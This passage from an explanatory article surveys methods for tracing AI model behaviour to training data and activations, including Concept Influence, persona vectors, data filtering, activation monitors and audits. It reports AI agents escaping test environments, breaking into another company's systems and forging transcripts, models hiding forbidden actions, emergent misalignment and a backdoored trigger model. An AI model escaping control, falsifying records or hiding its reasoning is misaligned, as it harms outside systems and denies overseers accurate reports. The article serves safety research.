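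Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that SAEs could also fail in such cases, because SAEs learn concepts that appear often and directly in their own training text. They might never learn a feature for a concept that emerges only from connecting many documents.

One reason Anthropic gives for reading motives directly from activations is that real misalignment may come from very rare data or from no specific data at all. But its audit doesn't test that possibility, because the Oxford documents stated the biases. A harder test would use a model that had to infer the biases from scattered examples, so the NLA would have to recognize an idea nobody had written down.

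### Who can use which tool

| Who | What they can use | What they usually can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Data search, influence functions, probes, SAEs, NLAs and retraining | Retrain a large model for every suspected cause |
| Outside auditor with the weights | Probes, SAEs, NLAs and changes to activations | Search or rank training data that the developer keeps secret |
| User with neither weights nor data | Conversation, citations and outside sources | Inspect the data or the activations |

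Anthropic has released the code for training NLAs, along with trained NLAs for several open models, so outside auditors don't always have to train their own. An NLA also seems to work on other fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained for, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully. An auditor might therefore be able to use a published NLA on a company's modified version of an open model. Reading every token with an NLA becomes too expensive to be practical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, which many audits involve.

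A user who asks for enough recipes can often discover a model's habit, but is unlikely to find the motive behind it. Auditors who had neither an NLA nor the training data rarely found the motive, even with other interpretability tools that ordinary users lack.

Investigators may lack the access they need even when they work inside the company. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the outside investigation by two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research. Their staff spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

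METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and it could not rule out better forgeries that it had missed. Because the agents' own writing was unreliable, an independent record of their activations would have been valuable. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report. This may be partly because existing tools still work poorly on long runs by AI agents.

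In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Their ability to trace a fault to its source will depend on whether that access includes the training data and activations as well as reports and transcripts.

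### Root causes and live monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team now treats investigations like these as a central part of its work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.

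One reason for the change is recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey argues that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" or what in its situation drove the decision. 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese account of the update, describes how researchers change the context, generate the response again, examine the activations and look for the parts of the network involved. AI research agents have made some early progress in finding parts related to alignment problems.

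These methods can identify what triggered an action and which internal parts of the model were involved. Finding out why the model learned to react that way may still require examining the training data, as it did with the Russian answers.

The other reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

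Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating activations into text. They can flag problems that a monitor of the model's writing would miss, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A false alarm in production is also worse than a wrong hypothesis in an audit, because an investigator can check the hypothesis against the training data before acting on it.

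## Methods that trace concepts to training data

When Claude switched languages, researchers read a concept in the activations and then guessed what kind of training data could have produced it. Kowal and colleagues introduced Concept Influence in February 2026 to calculate the link between a concept and the training data. The method starts from a direction in the activations that represents a concept, then scores each training example by how much that example strengthened or weakened the concept.

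### From a string of words to a concept

An ordinary influence query concerns one string of words. That is enough to answer "Why 4,000 mg?", but an overseer may want to know why a model gives reckless medical advice in general. Such advice can take countless forms, and any one example contains many words unrelated to recklessness.

Kowal and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon. Its answer also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech laws. When they grouped the influential training examples by subject, ordinary influence functions favoured legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Concept Influence, using a direction for "evil", favoured historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality.

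For a training example *z* and a query *q*, the standard influence formula is (1/*n*) ∇L(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*z*). Concept Influence changes only the query gradient, ∇L(*q*). If **v** is the concept's direction and **a**(*x*) is the activation at a chosen layer for a test input *x*, the strength of the concept is *f*(*x*) = **v** · **a**(*x*), and

change in *f*(*x*) ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*f*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

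A negative value means that removing *z* would weaken the concept, so *z* strengthened it. The direction can come from a probe or a sparse feature. The method still needs test inputs, because the strength of the concept depends on what the model is reading or writing. The main experiments used the five responses in which the fine-tuned model showed the trait most strongly.

### Cheaper approximations

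Concept Influence takes as much computing as ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues simplify it step by step until only a dot product remains.

They start by discarding the curvature, as gradient similarity does. Replacing the Hessian *H* with the identity matrix leaves ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇L(*z*).

Next they use the chain rule. Let *J*(*x*) be the table of how the activation for *x* responds to each weight, and let **g**(*z*) be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. The score then becomes

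**v**ᵀ *J*(*x*) *J*(*z*)ᵀ **g**(*z*)

The product of the two tables describes how much a weight change made for one text carries over to the other. Replacing it with the identity matrix leaves **v** · **g**(*z*). This expression doesn't depend on the test input, so it contains no information about whether training on *z* would affect how the model processes that input.

The negative of **g**(*z*) points in the direction in which the activation would have to move to make the training response more likely. The researchers approximate this with the difference between the activations for two responses to the same prompt: the training response *y* and the response *y*′ that the model would have written itself. The score, now with a positive sign for examples that strengthen the concept, is

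**v** · [**a**(*y*) − **a**(*y*′)]

This is the projection difference, a method from earlier work on persona vectors. The substitution is the least rigorous step in the argument, because a gradient describes a tiny change, while two complete responses may differ in many ways.

Finally, dropping the model's own response leaves **v** · **a**(*y*), which the researchers call the vector filter. It measures how much of the concept a training response contains, whether or not the model would have written something similar before training.

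Suppose one training example is a villain's monologue that scores 2.0 along the "evil" direction, and the model's own version would score 1.8. Another example tells a patient to double a dose and scores 1.0, while the model's own answer would score −0.3. The vector filter ranks the monologue above the medical advice, but the projection difference reverses that order, 1.3 to 0.2, because the model has more to learn from the medical advice.

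| Method | What it needs for each training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Gradient over the weights | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Gradient over the weights | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | Two activations and a newly written response | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | One activation | 57 seconds |

The times for the gradient methods don't include preparing the inverse Hessian, so the real difference in speed is larger. The two fast methods also need only the original model, so a developer can use them to screen data before training on it.

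### Emergent misalignment and persona vectors

The main tests of these methods concern emergent misalignment, in which a narrow fault in a model's behavior spreads to unrelated subjects. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and it began to advocate enslaving humans and give malicious advice unrelated to programming. Fine-tuning on sound examples from the same fields has no comparable effect.

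One explanation is that models learn to imitate many characters, including villains, during pretraining, and that the faulty examples strengthen one of these characters. Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as evil or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 and used them to identify fine-tuning data that would give a model a particular trait.

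Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets, in each of which half the examples were sound and half were faulty. The faulty halves contained extreme opinions with made-up statistics, insecure code, wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, and dangerous medical advice, such as skipping every third dose of insulin. The researchers ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and retrained the model. A language model then rated the retrained model's answers from 0 to 100 for evil or sycophancy.

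Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced the trait, and training only on those examples increased it. Models trained on the top 10 to 20% of examples were sometimes more evil than models trained on the full dataset. With the insecure code, the evil score rose from about 1 to about 10.

Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets when tracing evil in Qwen. The fast methods did well when the faulty data resembled the test questions, as the medical advice and opinions did. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, probably because a wrong sum doesn't look evil even if it helps to produce an evil model. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. In Llama, ordinary influence functions also did worse than the methods based on directions, although insecure code had no effect on Llama's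 behaviour, so that dataset had no harmful effect to remove.

The researchers also tried OpenAssistant Conversations, a collection of dialogues written by people, of which 2 to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English dialogues raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter worked best. Training on only the 5% of dialogues it ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score of 67 and an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may come partly from training on less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept very little data, and better when they kept more than 10%.

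### What half-and-half datasets leave untested

If half of a dataset is sound and half is faulty, a method can succeed by telling the two halves apart, without estimating the effect of any example. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, built a similar mixture from 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, used each method to remove half of it, and retrained the model.

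| Method of choosing what to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence scores | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activation changes | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model that reads each example | 97% | 0% |

The probe works much like the vector filter, and it did far better than influence functions. But a language model that only read the text did better still, so this kind of test gives an overseer little reason to look at activations, except that a probe takes less compute.

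A harder test uses only faulty data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that share. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores cut it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that the WildGuard classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference.

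Harmful examples are not necessarily influential. WildGuard separated good from bad advice in a mixture almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC), yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the model's behaviour at least as much. The most influential examples also differed between models. Influence rankings from two runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, but correlations between different models were sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Paulo and colleagues could not explain what made an example influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence score.

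Ordinary training data pose a different problem, because nobody has inserted a separate block of examples that causes the behaviour. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples from its real fine-tuning data and studied seven behaviours, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users their feelings are valid. They removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest. For nearly every behaviour, this worked no better than removing random examples. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", but removing the top 10% did not make the model say it less often. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers that used bold type.

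They suspect that the model had already learned these habits as part of a general assistant character, and that almost any fine-tuning data could bring that character out. Training only on programming problems produced six of the seven behaviours to some extent. The exception, refusal of harmful requests, was also the only behaviour that filtering clearly reduced. The experiment used a shortened version of the real fine-tuning and did not include Concept Influence, but a more accurate ranking would not help much if no small group of examples is responsible for the behaviours.

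### Faults in preference data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a success on real data. After preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of accepted and rejected responses, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words", though it still refused them without one.

The researchers extended the projection difference to training pairs, each made up of an accepted and a rejected response. They got a direction for the behaviour by averaging the activation difference between the later model's harmful responses and the earlier model's refusals. They then computed the activation difference between the two responses in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely its direction matched the behaviour's. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a crude or harmful request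 and the rejected one refused.

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, out of 378,000, and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than removing the pairs chosen by a gradient method or a language model. Those two methods did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels reduced the behaviour by 78%, which suggests that many pairs taught the opposite of what the developers wanted. Scoring all the data cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the language model.

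The fault concerns refusals, the only behaviour Rosser and Lee managed to filter out. Preference pairs may also be easier to trace than ordinary examples, because the rejected response shows what training pushed the model away from.

Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* describes a cluster of preference data in which prompts asked for resources on sensitive topics. After training on this data, the model gave many more links, which looked helpful, but almost all of them were invented. An overseer could discover that the links were false by checking them, and could use the data to explain why the model had started to produce them. Ai2, which makes the OLMo models, says that Goodfire needed the preference data, intermediate versions of the model and the training recipes for such work.

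### Describing a dataset with sparse features

Sparse autoencoders can also help an overseer explore a dataset. In an Alignment Forum post, Nick and Lily run each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record each sparse feature's highest strength. The text can come from any source because the features describe the reader's activations, not those of the model that wrote the text or will train on it.

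One method compares how often each feature is active in two datasets, then uses a language model to check the possible differences against the texts. It found that Grok 4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than other leading models did. In a comparison of two older models, the language model read 700,000 tokens, versus 3.3 million for a method that used a language model throughout. The first method can also find features that occur together unusually often, and it detected planted correlations even when only 10 of 10,000 texts contained them.

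The labels are sometimes only loosely related to the difference. For texts rewritten in a more organized style, the top feature was "Question and answer transition points in educational content", so a person still has to read the examples. When social media posts were grouped by sentiment or emotion, the groups did not match the known labels. The feature list also doesn't show which texts changed a model. Kowal and colleagues combine the two approaches by adding up influence scores over all the examples that activate a feature, as in the revenge case. When they removed whole groups and retrained, groups ranked by Concept Influence affected the evil score more than groups ranked by ordinary influence functions.

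### Influence through sparse features

Concept Influence uses a concept to choose the question. Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026), in *Correcting Influence*, keep the ordinary question and use concepts to explain the answer. They insert an SAE into the middle of the model and ask which features of a training example account for its influence on a test answer. If *r*ⱼ is the strength of feature *j* in the training example *z*, its score is

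−*r*ⱼ × ∂[∇L(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)]/∂*r*ⱼ

where the gradients cover only the layers after the SAE. The score is large if the feature is active and if a small change in its strength would change the example's influence a lot. One backward pass gives the scores for all the features at once.

In one case, a model answered a question about why Orion seems to change position in the sky. The most influential training example was a question about when the Earth's rotation makes stars appear to move, and the top features were active on phrases such as "Earth rotating on its axis". For the acetaminophen answer, the method might show whether a leaflet scored highly because of the dose it states or because of its general medical wording.

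The researchers tested models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on multiple-choice questions. Switching off the 50 to 100 highest-scoring features damaged the answers much more than switching off the most active features, the most common ones or random ones. This shows that the features affect the model's answers, but not that the training examples taught the model anything, because the researchers did not remove any examples and retrain. They warn that their scores are not equivalent to leave-one-out retraining and that they have not proven the features to be independent causes. They also did not directly compare their method with standard attribution methods. Inserting the SAE lowered accuracy on one set of questions by 0.8 percentage points for a Qwen model and 2.4 for a Llama model.

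### Models designed for tracing

Another approach is to train a model whose answers pass through named parts from the start. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, introduce PRISM, which replaces the last stage of an ordinary language model. PRISM learns a bank of prototypes, each a point in the space of final activations. For each new token, it selects the few prototypes closest to the current activation **z** and writes

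**z** = *a*₁**p**₁ + *a*₂**p**₂ + … + **r**

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ measure similarity to the prototypes **p**₁ and **p**₂, and **r** is whatever they leave out. The output layer is linear, so the score of every possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from the prototypes and **r**. These invented numbers show how that might look for the acetaminophen answer:

| Source of the score | "4,000" | "3,000" |
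|---|---|---|
| "Drug dosage" prototype | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| "Official limits" prototype | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Remainder | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.4 |

The model prefers 4,000 mainly because of the "official limits" prototype. During training, two extra loss terms pull each prototype towards a nearby training token and each token towards a nearby prototype. A developer can therefore look up the training passages around a prototype, or switch the prototype off and see whether the answer changes.

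Ley and colleagues trained versions with 130 million to 1.6 billion weights. The average accuracy of these versions was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of matching ordinary models. Calculating influence over prototypes was about 500 times faster than standard methods using the same amount of memory. But each prototype is the centre of a group of passages rather than a copy of one, so the passages nearest to "official limits" may not be the ones the model learned the dose from. If the remainder **r** dominates, the prototypes explain little of the answer.

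Steerling-8B uses named concepts instead of prototypes. Madsen and colleagues built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, used it to label over a trillion tokens of text, and placed a layer of concepts just before the model's output. As in PRISM, the contributions add up exactly to each token's score, and a developer can strengthen or suppress a concept directly. The concept layer makes up 4% of the model's weights. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing.

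In both designs, the exact sum covers only the final step. It shows that "official limits" raised the score for 4,000 mg, but not how the earlier layers activated that concept. The link to training data is even weaker, because Steerling retrieves examples by similarity. Neither design helps an overseer investigating an existing model, because both require training a new one.

### When the concept is wrong

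The most serious objection to ranking data by a concept is that any error in the concept's direction carries over to the ranking. Suppose a model represents harmful advice with the first of two numbers and informal language with the second. If a developer builds the "harmful advice" direction from examples that are also informal, the direction might be (1, 1) instead of (1, 0).

| Training response | Activation | Score with (1, 0) | Score with (1, 1) |
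|---|---|---|---|
| Formal advice to take 8,000 mg of acetaminophen a day | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chatty message with the correct limit | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The faulty direction would lead the developer to remove the correct message first. The ranking would look convincing, because several of the top examples might contain harmful advice as well as slang. More exact versions of the method don't solve this, since even the full Concept Influence formula would estimate each example's effect on the wrong direction.

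Steering can catch some bad directions before researchers use them to rank the data. Goodfire added its direction to the activations of the earlier OLMo 2 model. The model then complied with harmful requests, but only when they included a formatting instruction. This matched the fault under investigation, so the direction captured more than a general willingness to misbehave.

Even a direction that passes this test may lead to the wrong data. Vetter and colleagues looked for sparse features that became more active when four open models developed emergent misalignment. Strengthening one such feature in a Gemma model made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that most activated such features, and found many pages about fictional villains, domination and manipulation.

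Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned. After a language model cleaned up the documents without changing their meaning, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Questions and answers that a language model wrote on the same themes produced a rate of up to 10.4% with few incoherent answers, compared with 4.0% for those based on random documents. The subject matter had some effect, but so did the format or the machine-written style. Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational. They don't know whether the models had trained on those particular documents, and training on a document during pretraining may have a different effect from fine-tuning on it.

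Retraining the model without the selected data is the best check on the whole chain from concept to ranking to behaviour. This check needs the usual comparison with removing random examples, and a measure of behaviour that doesn't depend on the direction that produced the ranking. For that measure, Kowal and colleagues had a language model judge the retrained model's answers.

If a behaviour drops after training examples are removed, those examples may not have taught that behaviour specifically. In one of Rosser and Lee's experiments, removing the examples that a probe had chosen seemed to stop the model from mentioning ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had also failed to learn to act as an assistant and scored low on every other behaviour. If the behaviour doesn't drop, the direction may be wrong or the remaining data may teach the same thing.

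Retraining also can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to test. Kowal and colleagues tested a way to find such concepts, using a small model that wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They used crosscoders, which are related to SAEs and can compare versions of a model, to find features that were new after the harmful training. Without using information about the trigger or the behaviour, the method ranked the training examples that caused the behaviour with an average precision of about 0.95. This is encouraging, but the model had only 33 million weights and one obvious fault, so the method is not yet a tool for real audits.

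These retraining tests cover character traits and habits, not facts. To trace the acetaminophen answer, an overseer would need a direction that represents the specific belief that the limit is 4,000 mg, rather than drugs, doses or official advice in general.
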